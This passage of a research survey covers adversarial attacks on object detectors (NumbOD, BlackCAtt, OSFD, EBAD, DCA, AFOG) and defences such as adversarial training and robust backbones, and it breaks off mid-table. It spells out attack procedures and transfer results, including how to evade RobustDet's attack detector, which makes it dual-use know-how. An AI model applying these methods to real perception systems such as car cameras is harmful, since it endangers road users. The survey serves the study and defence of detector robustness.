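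With a perturbation budget of 8/255, NumbOD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 50.98% to 0.38%, and lowered the mAP of all nine detectors that Zhou and colleagues attacked to below 6%. They don't report testing a perturbation made on one detector against another. The results are therefore evidence that many designs are vulnerable to white-box attacks, but they don't show whether the frequency loss helps with transfer.

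BlackCAtt, the attack in *Out-of-the-box*, also avoids the need for transfer, in its case by sending images directly to the victim instead of using a surrogate. It masks parts of an image and checks the output to find a minimal set of pixels that still produces the detection when the rest are masked. It then perturbs only those pixels. On COCO, 62.45% of these sets extended beyond the object's box, and changing only the pixels outside the box sometimes removed the detection.

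The same pixel sets can guide other query-based attacks. Square Attack added a false object to a YOLOv11 model's output in 79.2% of cases by altering 99% of the image's values. When restricted to the important pixels, it succeeded in 70.4% of cases and altered 5% of the values. The average number of queries also fell from 107 to 23.

That last figure is misleading on its own, because finding the pixels takes about 2,125 calls to the victim detector. For a single attack, the guided version needs about 20 times as many calls as the ordinary one. The extra calls are easier to justify if the attacker reuses the pixel set for several kinds of attack on the same image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a defender might also notice so many queries. BlackCAtt's main tests used only images with a single detection, which are easier to attack than a busy street scene.

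### A common test of transfer

Papers on transfer tend to use their own detectors and measures, so the benchmark by Winter and colleagues is useful for comparing attacks. They tested each attack on seven detectors trained on COCO, using images from PASCAL VOC. The table gives the fall in mAP as a percentage of each detector's clean score. A dagger marks a detector used to produce the perturbation.

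| Victim | Backbone | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 92.1% † | 74.5% † | 91.3% † | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7% † | 72.5% † | 90.7% | 95.7% † | 89.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
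| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% † |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra output that outlines each object, YOLOX is an anchor-free member of the YOLO family, and DINO is a more recent relative of DETR. Swin is a transformer backbone that comes in several sizes, from Swin-T (the smallest) to Swin-L (the largest). The EBAD column is for the version that queried YOLOv3.

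OSFD transfers far better than the other attacks. When computed on YOLOv3, it cut the mAP of YOLOv3 and five other detectors by at least 84%. CAA and EBAD greatly reduced their surrogates' performance but cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO by less than a fifth. OSFD's perturbations were also less visible at these settings, with an average LPIPS of about 0.20, compared with 0.31 for CAA and 0.40 for EBAD, so visibility doesn't explain its advantage. However, OSFD is slow, taking 44 seconds per image.

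The comparison is a little unfair to CAA and EBAD, which are designed to change labels, not to lower mAP in general. But they lowered mAP by more than 70% on their surrogates, so their different aim can't explain why they do so much less damage on other detectors.

Phantom Sponges, the universal attack on NMS, behaved differently from all of these. It lowered mAP by 16.0% on YOLOv3, the detector Winter and colleagues used to compute the attack, and by slightly more on FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX. DINO's mAP fell by only 2.3%. These drops are small partly because the attack tries to preserve real detections. They don't show whether the attack slowed the other detectors down.

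### Why DINO lost so little

Winter and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers, but their figures don't fit that description very well. A transformer in either the backbone or the detector itself is not enough on its own to stop OSFD. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5% to an attack computed on YOLOv3, which is convolutional. DETR, which has a transformer in the detector, lost 89.5%.

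Shared backbones explain more of the pattern. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR have very different designs, but all three use ResNet-50 in this benchmark. OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN cut FCOS and DETR by 96.7% and 93.4%, about as much as it cut Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN, which has nearly the same design as Faster R-CNN but a different backbone, lost less (77.6%). The contrast is much larger with CAA, although CAA attacks a detector's outputs and not its features. FCOS and DETR lost 41.2% and 54.7%, and Mask R-CNN lost 15.8%.

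DINO's results also suggest that attacks transfer better between detectors with similar backbones. Switching the surrogate from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN changes the backbone from ResNet-50 to Swin-T, leaves most of the design the same, and raises DINO's loss from 15.4% to 40.2%. A loss of that size is hard to reconcile with Winter and colleagues' conclusion that "all tested attacks fail to transfer" to detectors like DINO. But backbone similarity can't fully explain the results, because the attack from YOLOv3 damaged DINO more than the one from Faster R-CNN, and neither surrogate uses Swin.

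Even with the Mask R-CNN surrogate, DINO still detected most objects. Its Classification Success Ratio fell by 18.5%, from 96.9% to about 79%, so nearly four in five real objects still had a well-placed box with the right label. AP_loc fell by 43.4%. Much of the lost mAP must therefore come from false or badly placed boxes that ranked above correct ones. For a car that has to detect pedestrians, this failure is less serious than the drop in mAP suggests.

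The benchmark can't separate the effect of DINO's design from the effects of its size and training. Its Swin-L backbone is much larger than Swin-T, and it had the highest clean mAP of the seven detectors. Winter and colleagues didn't test DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone or Mask R-CNN with Swin-L, either of which would help show which difference matters.

DINO also had an advantage because it never served as a surrogate. Winter and colleagues point out that the code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD relies on older software that doesn't include detectors like DINO. A low transfer rate from other models is weak evidence that DINO would resist an attack computed on DINO itself. Attacks like AFOG do work on DETR when the attacker has DETR's weights.

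### Weaker attacks on more detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested 49 pairings of surrogate and victim, using EBAD with a budget of 10/255. They concluded that a shared backbone doesn't guarantee a large fall in mAP, which at first seems to contradict the OSFD results. For example, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR all use ResNet-50. With perturbations made on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet lost 19.05% of its mAP, more than the 17.44% lost by Faster R-CNN itself, but FCOS lost only 6.57% and DETR 7.37%.

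Attacks transferred modestly better between detectors with the same backbone. Across the four ResNet-50 victims, perturbations made on another ResNet-50 detector lowered mAP by 9.9% on average, compared with 7.9% for perturbations made on detectors with other backbones. Nearly all of the difference came from two of the victims, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and there was no difference for DETR.

EBAD may have been too weak in this test to reveal much about transfer. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues found that random noise with the same budget lowered the mAP of FCOS by 4.4% and of DETR by 5.5%, not far below the losses from the attack. Even when DETR itself was the surrogate, EBAD lowered its mAP by only 8.01%. Winter and colleagues used three times the budget, and OSFD also targets the features that a backbone passes on, so a shared backbone had more chance to affect transfer.

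The pairings also show that a detector's weakness to white-box attacks is a poor predictor of its weakness to transferred attacks. A YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the largest loss of any detector from its own perturbation (43.38%) but the smallest average loss from perturbations made on other models (4.41%).

Nguyen and colleagues then tested ready-made EBAD images on many more detectors. They refer to 26 unseen detectors but report results for 23, and they had used three to five of those to produce the images, depending on the set. They made each set with different surrogates and queried RetinaNet. The table gives the percentage fall in mAP for some of the detectors that were not used to make the images. GLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on text as well as images, and RTMDet is a recent one-stage detector.

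| Victim | Backbone | Random noise | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | The same two plus FCOS and SSD | YOLOv3 and GLIP (Swin-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.2% | 19.8% | 27.6% | 12.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% | 12.2% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNetV2 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| RTMDet-L | Its own | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
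| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.9% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% |

Going from two surrogates to four increased the damage to every unseen detector. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the larger group's variety, but they didn't test four similar surrogates, so the number of surrogates could also explain the increase.

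Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP made the attack weaker on most of the older detectors but stronger on Grounding DINO with Swin-T, where the loss rose from 5.8% to 8.0%. This again suggests that resemblance between detectors matters, although GLIP and Grounding DINO both use text in addition to sharing a backbone.

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that newer detectors lost less, but these detectors were also less sensitive to plain noise. With the two original surrogates, the attack did roughly three to four times as much damage as noise to Libra R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and about twice as much to RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO. So part of the newer models' apparent resistance to attack is a general tolerance of disturbed images. An older detector, YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2, also lost only 7.0%, even though the surrogates included YOLOv3 with another backbone.

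### Small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also split these results by object size and found that mAP fell most on small objects, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. With the two original surrogates, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lost 27.2% of its mAP on small objects, 16.9% on medium ones and 13.5% on large ones, which cover more than 96 by 96 pixels. Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 11.9%, 5.5% and 1.5%, respectively.

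The finding holds for nearly every detector on the list, but the reason is unclear. Small objects may be more sensitive to any disturbance, not to adversarial patterns in particular. Nguyen and colleagues leave this possibility open because they report the effect of random noise only for all sizes together. Detectors also tend to score lower on small objects even without an attack, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage drop.

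The average across object sizes can hide an important loss. Grounding DINO's accuracy fell by 4.1% overall, but by almost three times as much on objects that occupy fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. A pedestrian far down the road may appear that small in a car's camera.

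## Whether anchors themselves cause the weakness

Most of the attacks described so far target anchor-based detectors, which makes it tempting to blame the anchors. At least three explanations fit the results, and they make different predictions:

- **Preset boxes.** Thousands of overlapping anchors depend on the same pixels, so one change disturbs many of them. If this is the cause, removing the anchors and keeping everything else should make a detector much harder to attack.
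- **The backbone.** Everything a detector predicts comes from the backbone's features, and an attack that corrupts those features corrupts the boxes too. Detectors with the same backbone should then fail to a similar extent, with or without anchors, and changing the backbone should matter more than removing the anchors.
- **Training.** Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered photographs and does nothing to keep the output stable under tiny changes. Every design should then fail against a strong attack computed on it, and different training should help even if the design stays the same.

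More than one explanation could be true, but the case against anchors has a problem because many anchor-free detectors make just as many overlapping predictions. CenterNet normally has one position for every four pixels in each direction, so a 512 by 512 image gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 candidate centres. YOLOv3 has 10,647 anchors for a 416 by 416 input.

### What separates the two kinds of detector

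*Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* (2019) compares RetinaNet, which has anchors, with FCOS, which has none but otherwise resembles it closely. The two differ in three ways:

- RetinaNet normally has nine anchors at each position on the feature map, while FCOS has a single point.
- RetinaNet chooses its positive examples, the candidates it trains to report an object, by the IoU between anchor and object. FCOS chooses points that lie inside the object's box, on the feature map meant for objects of that size.
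- RetinaNet adjusts an anchor to fit the object, while FCOS predicts the distances from the point to the four sides of the box.

The choice of positive examples can matter a lot for objects with unusual shapes. Suppose a lamp post fills a box 40 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the only anchor at its centre is 128 pixels square. They share 40 × 128 = 5,120 square pixels and together cover 19,264, so their IoU is 0.27. An IoU rule would normally treat that anchor as background, but FCOS treats the same position as a positive example because it lies inside the post's box.

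To separate these effects, the paper gave RetinaNet one anchor per position and the same training refinements as FCOS, then varied the remaining differences one at a time. The four resulting versions all used a ResNet-50 backbone, and the table gives their mAP on COCO.

| How training picks positive examples | Adjusting a box | Measuring from a point |
|---|---|---|
| By IoU | 37.0% | 36.9% |
| By position and size | 37.8% | 37.8% |

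The rule for choosing positive examples accounted for the whole accuracy gap, and starting from a box or a point made almost no difference. These results cover only accuracy on clean images, so they don't show whether anchors make a detector easier to attack. But they suggest that an anchor matters mainly as a rule for training, which makes the first and third explanations harder to separate than they seem.

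### The nearest thing to a fair test

The ideal test would attack each of those four detectors using its own weights, a loss suited to its outputs and the same perturbation budget for all four. Researchers would train each detector several times, because separately trained copies of the same model can respond differently to an attack, and then repeat the test with another backbone. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

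Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing whether anchors cause the weakness, with 49 pairings of surrogate and victim models. The table shows how much EBAD lowered each detector's mAP when the perturbations were computed on that detector, and the average drop when they were computed on each of the other six models.

| Detector | Anchors | Backbone | Own perturbations | Other models' perturbations |
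|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Yes | ResNet-50 | 27.40% | 11.10% |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | ResNet-50 | 17.44% | 9.96% |
| FCOS | No | ResNet-50 | 18.27% | 6.62% |
| DETR | No | ResNet-50 | 8.01% | 7.85% |
| YOLOv3 | Yes | Darknet-53 | 22.83% | 5.10% |
| YOLOv3 | Yes | MobileNetV2 | 43.38% | 4.41% |

When each detector was attacked with perturbations made for it, RetinaNet lost 9 points more than FCOS, as expected if anchors cause the weakness. But Faster R-CNN, which also has anchors and the same backbone, lost slightly less than FCOS. Changing YOLOv3's backbone while keeping its anchors changed the result by more than 20 points, though the two versions may also differ in other ways, such as input size.

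These figures are rough because they come from 500 images. A sample of that size may contain only one or two examples of some of COCO's 80 classes, yet each class contributes 1.25 points to the maximum mAP. When Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on Faster R-CNN with all 5,000 images, the loss was 22.37% instead of 17.44%, a difference more than half as large as the gap between RetinaNet and FCOS.

EBAD is also only one attack, and it was weak here. It removed 8% of DETR's mAP, while AFOG removes about 90%. The differences in the table may partly reflect how well EBAD's loss suits each detector.

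A better comparison comes from the ready-made EBAD images that Nguyen and colleagues tested on many more detectors. Three of those detectors had a ResNet-101 backbone, and none of the three was used to make the images. The test covered all 5,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage fall in mAP.

| Detector with ResNet-101 | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
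|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (anchors) | 5.32% | 15.14% | 23.29% | 12.15% |
| RetinaNet (anchors) | 5.20% | 15.45% | 23.09% | 12.50% |
| FCOS (no anchors) | 4.79% | 14.70% | 24.27% | 11.45% |

The largest difference between FCOS and Faster R-CNN in any column is 1.2 points. FCOS did slightly better on two sets of attacked images and slightly worse on the third, the only set whose surrogates included a smaller FCOS. With a ResNeXt-101 backbone the gap was a little wider, at 20.3% for FCOS and 22.7% for Faster R-CNN on the four-surrogate images. So anchors made very little difference to this transferred attack when the backbone was the same, though a white-box attack could still reveal a larger difference.

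### Attacking a detector that has no anchors

Liao, Wang and colleagues developed the early attacks on anchor-free detectors, targeting CenterNet. In *Category-wise Attack* (2020), they argued that DAG and UEA could not work on such a detector because they attack proposals and CenterNet has none. In *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021), they added that DAG attacks only one proposal per step, which makes it slow and ties the perturbation too closely to one box.

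DAG adds up the gradients of all the boxes that still have their true label, and Lébé and colleagues later ran it on FCOS, an anchor-free detector. CenterNet needs a different list of targets because it finds boxes from the peaks of a heatmap. It produces one heatmap per class, a grid of scores for whether an object's centre lies at each position.

The team found that attacks failed in two ways. Sometimes a neighbouring position replaced the attacked centre. In other cases, new peaks appeared at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves, and CenterNet still reported a person. The team therefore also attacked "runner-up" positions, which score slightly too low for CenterNet to report. CenterNet's reporting threshold is 0.3, and the attack targets every position that scores above 0.1.

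The dense version of the attack, DCA, works as follows:

1. Run CenterNet and collect the target positions for each class it has detected.
2. For each class, add up the classification loss over all its targets and compute the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Divide each class's gradient by its own largest value, then add the gradients together.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of the total's sign.
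5. Run CenterNet again and drop any target that has changed class or fallen below 0.1. Repeat from step 2 until no targets remain or 30 steps have passed.

Step 3 stops one class from dominating. If the largest value in the "person" gradient is 8 and the largest in the "dog" gradient is 0.5, a plain sum would mostly reflect the "person" gradient. Dividing each gradient by its largest value gives both a maximum of 1. Apart from this step and the choice of targets, DCA is very close to PGD. Its total budget is 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 levels out of 255.

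A sparse version, SCA, changes as few pixels as possible. It approximates the boundary between right and wrong answers as a flat surface, then changes the most influential pixel values one at a time until the image reaches that surface.

*Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work and reported fuller results. With a DLA-34 backbone, DCA cut CenterNet's mAP from 79% to 5% on PASCAL VOC and from 37% to 0.2% on COCO. DAG, whose first author is a different Xie, cut Faster R-CNN's from 35% to 4% on COCO, so a detector without anchors can fail as completely as one with them. SCA cut CenterNet's mAP on VOC to 11% by changing only 0.3% of the pixels, but it took almost two minutes per image.

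The runner-up positions helped the attack less than the early failures suggest. The attack removed about 90% of mAP with a threshold of 0.1, and a little more than 10 points less with a threshold of 0.3, which excludes those positions. This suggests that attacking only the reported positions would still remove most of CenterNet's mAP, although the team describes examples in which mAP barely changed.

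### From CenterNet back to Faster R-CNN

Perturbations computed on CenterNet, an anchor-free detector, also weaken anchor-based detectors, which suggests that the attacks don't rely on anchors. Xie, Hu and colleagues saved the attacked images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, before testing them on other detectors. DCA perturbations from CenterNet with DLA-34 lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 71% to 53%, and SCA perturbations lowered it to 44%. SSD's mAP fell less, from 74% to 67% with DCA and 62% with SCA.

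DAG perturbations from Faster R-CNN barely affected the same CenterNet, which fell from 77% to 75%. But DAG's changes were fainter than DCA's, and JPEG compression destroys most of their effect. In the 2021 tests, Faster R-CNN's mAP under its own DAG perturbations was 60% after compression. CenterNet's small drop therefore doesn't mean that anchor-free detectors are more robust.

Compression also explains why the two papers report different results for how well SCA transfers. Both divide the victim's relative loss of mAP by the surrogate's. For SCA from DLA-34 to Faster R-CNN, the ratio is 0.82 in the 2021 paper and 0.44 in the 2023 paper, even though Faster R-CNN's mAP is 44% in both. The 2021 paper measured the surrogate's loss after compression had removed much of SCA's strength, and the 2023 paper apparently measured it before compression.

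The choice of surrogate backbone had a much larger effect than either of these details. On COCO, DCA perturbations computed on CenterNet with a ResNet-18 backbone lowered the mAP of CornerNet, another anchor-free detector, from 43% to 38%. Those computed with a DLA-34 backbone lowered it to 13%.

### AFOG and detection transformers

CenterNet and FCOS still make a prediction at every position on a grid. DETR makes only 100 predictions per image, so it is a stricter test of the idea that dense candidates cause the weakness. AFOG, a strong white-box attack by Yahn and colleagues, works on DETR anyway.

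AFOG keeps two arrays the size of the image, a perturbation P and an attention map A, and multiplies them value by value:

x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

P starts as random noise and every value of A starts at 1. At each step, AFOG computes a loss L that rises as the detector's boxes and labels move away from its original output. It updates both arrays:

A ← A + α_A · norm(∂L/∂A),  P ← P + α_P · sign(∂L/∂P)

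The gradient for A at any pixel value is the image gradient multiplied by P. A grows where P pushes the loss up, which strengthens the change, and shrinks where P pushes it down. A also changes most where the gradient is steepest, so the map restores some of the steepness information that an ordinary sign step discards.

Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve detection transformers, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 0.031. They added a vanishing form, which is meant to make the detector return no objects, and a fabrication form, which treats even low-confidence candidates as real objects. The table gives COCO mAP for six of the twelve transformers.

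| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing form | Fabrication form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

AlignDETR and DETA look fairly resistant to the basic attack, but both fail under the other two forms. At least one form reduced each of the twelve detectors to an mAP of 5.1% or less. A detector can therefore appear robust in a ranking based on a single attack, like the one from EBAD, only because the attack is poorly matched to it.

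AFOG's attention map helps, but most of the damage doesn't depend on it. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%, on the InternImage detector. AFOG cut that detector's mAP from 56.9% to 7.3%, so without the map it would have fallen to about 10%. Without the map, AFOG is essentially PGD on a detection loss. When AFOG fails, the detector usually still finds the main subject of the photograph. In one example, the map missed a fire hydrant altogether, and DETR still detected it.

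AFOG also works on detectors with anchors. On PASCAL VOC it cut SSD300 from 76.11% to 0.50%, YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 2.28% and Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 2.38%. These relative losses are larger than DETR's, but the datasets, backbones and training all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to anchors.

### What resizing does to AFOG

AFOG's effect on DETR largely disappears when the attacked images are resized. In Winter and colleagues' test, DETR's mAP was 80.3% on clean images, 13.23% on attacked images at the size used to compute the attack, and 66.56% on attacked images at the photographs' original dimensions. They allowed the attack to change pixel values by up to 30 levels out of 255, almost four times the limit in the original AFOG tests.

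DETR usually enlarges a photograph before processing it. A VOC image of 500 by 375 pixels becomes about 1,067 by 800, which is more than four times as many pixels. Shrinking the attacked image merges or discards much of that extra detail, and enlarging the image again can't recover it.

This seriously limits an attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file. But it is only weak evidence that DETR is robust, because resizing is a form of weighted averaging and a gradient can pass through it. An attacker could include the resizing in the calculation and optimise the original pixels directly, which Winter and colleagues don't report trying. Chow and colleagues found the same problem with an anchor-based detector, YOLOv3, where shrinking the attacked images weakened TOG.

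### How much anchors can explain

Anchors are not necessary for the weakness. CenterNet, DETR and DINO all lose most of their mAP to attacks computed on them. DINO with a Swin-L backbone lost only 15% to 40% of its mAP when Winter and colleagues attacked it with OSFD perturbations from other models, but it lost 87% under AFOG, so its apparent resistance depended largely on the attacker not having its weights.

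It is still unclear whether anchors make the weakness somewhat worse. The ResNet-101 comparison suggests a small effect at most for transferred attacks, and there is no equally clean comparison for white-box attacks. DETA hints that anchors may not make it worse. This transformer went back to choosing positive examples by IoU and removing duplicates with NMS, yet it kept more of its mAP under basic AFOG than DINO with Swin-L did. However, the two models were trained differently, and DETA's advantage nearly disappeared under the vanishing form of AFOG.

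The backbone has a clearer influence, particularly on which attacks transfer, but changing its architecture doesn't remove the weakness. In AFOG's tests of DINO detectors with seven different backbones, the basic attack removed between 80% and 93% of mAP. How the backbone was trained may matter more than its design. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) made detectors much more robust by starting from adversarially trained backbones, without changing the detectors' structure. On this evidence, replacing an anchor-based detector with an anchor-free one is not a defence, though it may be worthwhile for speed or accuracy.

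## How detectors can be made to resist attack

Most defences keep a detector's design and change its training. The most common is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even when an attacker makes each image as harmful as the perturbation budget allows:

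minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ( L_cls(θ, x + δ, O) + L_loc(θ, x + δ, O) ) ]

Here E is the average over the training images, O is the list of real objects in an image, and L_cls and L_loc are the class and position losses. The inner maximization attacks the current detector, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Training alternates between the two because a perturbation computed for one set of weights may have little effect once the weights change.

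A classifier's objective has the same form but only one loss. The detector's objective is harder to solve, partly because it takes more computation. In their study of robust backbones, Li and colleagues say that attacking every batch with ten steps of PGD takes ten times as much computation as ordinary training. They also argue that adversarial training needs more data than detection datasets provide. The usual training set for PASCAL VOC has 16,551 images and COCO's has 118,287, while ImageNet, the usual training set for classifiers, has more than a million.

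A detector's class and position losses can also conflict. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found that attacking either loss alone in an SSD detector damaged both the labels and the boxes, since both depend on the same backbone. But at individual pixels, the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. Suppose that raising a pixel value by one level raises the class loss by 0.03 and lowers the position loss by 0.02. An attack on the class loss would raise the pixel value, while an attack on the position loss would lower it. An attack on the sum of the losses would raise the pixel value, but this would increase the sum by only 0.01.

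Zhang and Wang's training rule keeps the two attacks separate. From a random starting point x̃ within the budget, it takes one full step on each loss:

x_cls = Π( x̃ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L_cls) ),  x_loc = Π( x̃ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L_loc) )

It then trains on whichever image has the higher total loss. For example, if x_cls gives a class loss of 3.0 and a position loss of 1.0, its total is 4.0. If x_loc gives 1.5 and 2.0, its total is 3.5, so the detector trains on x_cls.

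The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC for SSD detectors that Zhang and Wang trained in different ways. The adversarial perturbations change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

| Training images | Clean | Class attack | Position attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| Class attacks | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 28.0% | 43.4% |
| Position attacks | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 17.2% | 43.6% |
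| Attacks on both losses added together | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| The worse of the two single attacks | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% | 44.9% |

All four kinds of adversarial training made the detector more resistant to attack, but they lowered its score on clean images by 20 to 33 points. Oddly, training on position attacks protected the detector from class attacks slightly better than training on class attacks did, and the reverse was also true.

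Zhang and Wang blame the poor result for the combined loss on the conflict between gradients. This explanation is incomplete. An attack on the combined loss can use any image within the budget, including the two that their rule chooses between, so a perfect search would find an example at least as strong as either. If their rule helps, it must be because of how a one-step attack searches or how the detector learns from the results.

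### Stronger tests of the same defences

Two later methods were meant to improve on this training. Class-aware training, a 2021 method that Li and colleagues describe, weights each object's loss according to how many objects of its class are in the image. Without this weighting, an attack on a street scene with ten parked cars and one pedestrian would mostly target the cars. RobustDet, from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, adds a small network that detects whether an image looks attacked and adjusts the detector's convolution filters accordingly. It was presented as a way to gain robustness with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

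Li and colleagues tested all three methods with a stronger attack. Earlier tests had used PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, which makes the search crude. Li and colleagues kept the budget at 8 but took 20 steps of size 2. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, class attack | SSD, position attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, class attack | Faster R-CNN, position attack |
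|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, losses added together | 54.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Zhang and Wang's rule | 55.3% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Class-aware | 54.2% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 58.2% | 19.1% | 39.8% |
| RobustDet | 75.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% | – | – | – |
| Losses added together, robust backbone | 58.2% | 25.2% | 44.8% | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

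Neither Zhang and Wang's rule nor class-aware training did noticeably better than adding the losses together. The gradients of the losses may well conflict, but avoiding the conflict made no clear difference here.

RobustDet's paper reports an mAP of 41.5% under the class attack, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7%, slightly worse than a detector with no defence. They used the published code and weights with the same budget, and changed only the step size. They found that RobustDet's network for spotting attacked images reacted only to large changes, so an attack could evade it by using small steps.

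Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, got somewhat better results when they built RobustDet's filters into a Faster R-CNN for driving images. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 16, the modified detector's mAP was 6.2%, against 0.18% for the ordinary version. But mAP on clean images fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. They think better training settings could improve both of the modified detector's figures.

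Small choices in training can matter more than the rule for picking examples. In *LipSSD*, Lébé and colleagues used Zhang and Wang's rule to train SSD both with and without batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images. Leaving it out raised clean mAP from 46.6% to 64.1% and mAP under the class attack from 7.5% to 16.8%.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The last row of the table shows the method that Li and colleagues recommend. Earlier defences started with a backbone trained on unaltered images, then trained the whole detector on attacked ones. Li and colleagues start with a backbone that has already had adversarial training as an ImageNet classifier, which gives it far more data to learn from. They then train the detector adversarially, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of the usual value to preserve what it has learned.

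For Faster R-CNN, this raised mAP under the class attack from 19.0% to 32.2% and clean mAP from 58.5% to 69.7%. The clean score is still about 11 points below that of an ordinary detector.

The backbone accounts for most of the improvement. When Li and colleagues changed only the starting backbone to a robust one, mAP under attack rose from 19.0% to 29.0%. When they froze the robust backbone so that detection training could not change it, mAP under attack was 30.0%. The learning rate matters too. With the AdamW optimiser and the full learning rate, the same robust backbone gave only 21.2%, presumably because fast updates overwrote the features that made it robust.

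Li and colleagues made adversarial training about as fast as ordinary training by using a shortcut called FreeAT. It goes over each batch four times, each time using a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The resulting detector had an mAP of 32.2% under the class attack, compared with 32.4% when trained with ten full steps of PGD. Training the robust classifier still takes three or four times as long as training an ordinary one, but several trained ones are available for free.

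Li and colleagues used the method on COCO, with a budget of 4, for three very different detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. Under the class attack, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 25.5% for Faster R-CNN, 25.2% for FCOS and 27.7% for DN-DETR, a variant of DETR. Having anchors made almost no difference. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which resists attacks better as a classifier, raised all three to about 32%.

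These scores are far above the near-zero scores of undefended detectors, but they would still be poor for a car's detector. Faster R-CNN with the better backbone scored 55.4% on clean images and 32.4% under attack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 version scored 62.2% on clean images. Scores were lowest on small objects. With ResNet-50, the three detectors had an mAP of between 5% and 7% on them under the class attack, averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. Most of the errors were missed objects or boxes drawn around background.

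### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues studied which attacks work best as training data. They further trained COCO-trained detectors on attacked images from PASCAL VOC, running YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20. They used EBAD and CAA, which make the detector mislabel objects; OSFD, which distorts features; and Phantom Sponges, which adds false boxes.

Winter and colleagues trained on fixed sets of attacked images, which is a looser form of adversarial training than the min-max objective. They probably chose this to save computing time. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, so attacking the 5,011 training images once takes about 61 hours. Repeating this for each of 50 epochs would take more than four months.

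The table gives mAP for YOLOv3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their ε settings, and the OSFD column is for perturbations made on YOLOv3.

| Further training on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
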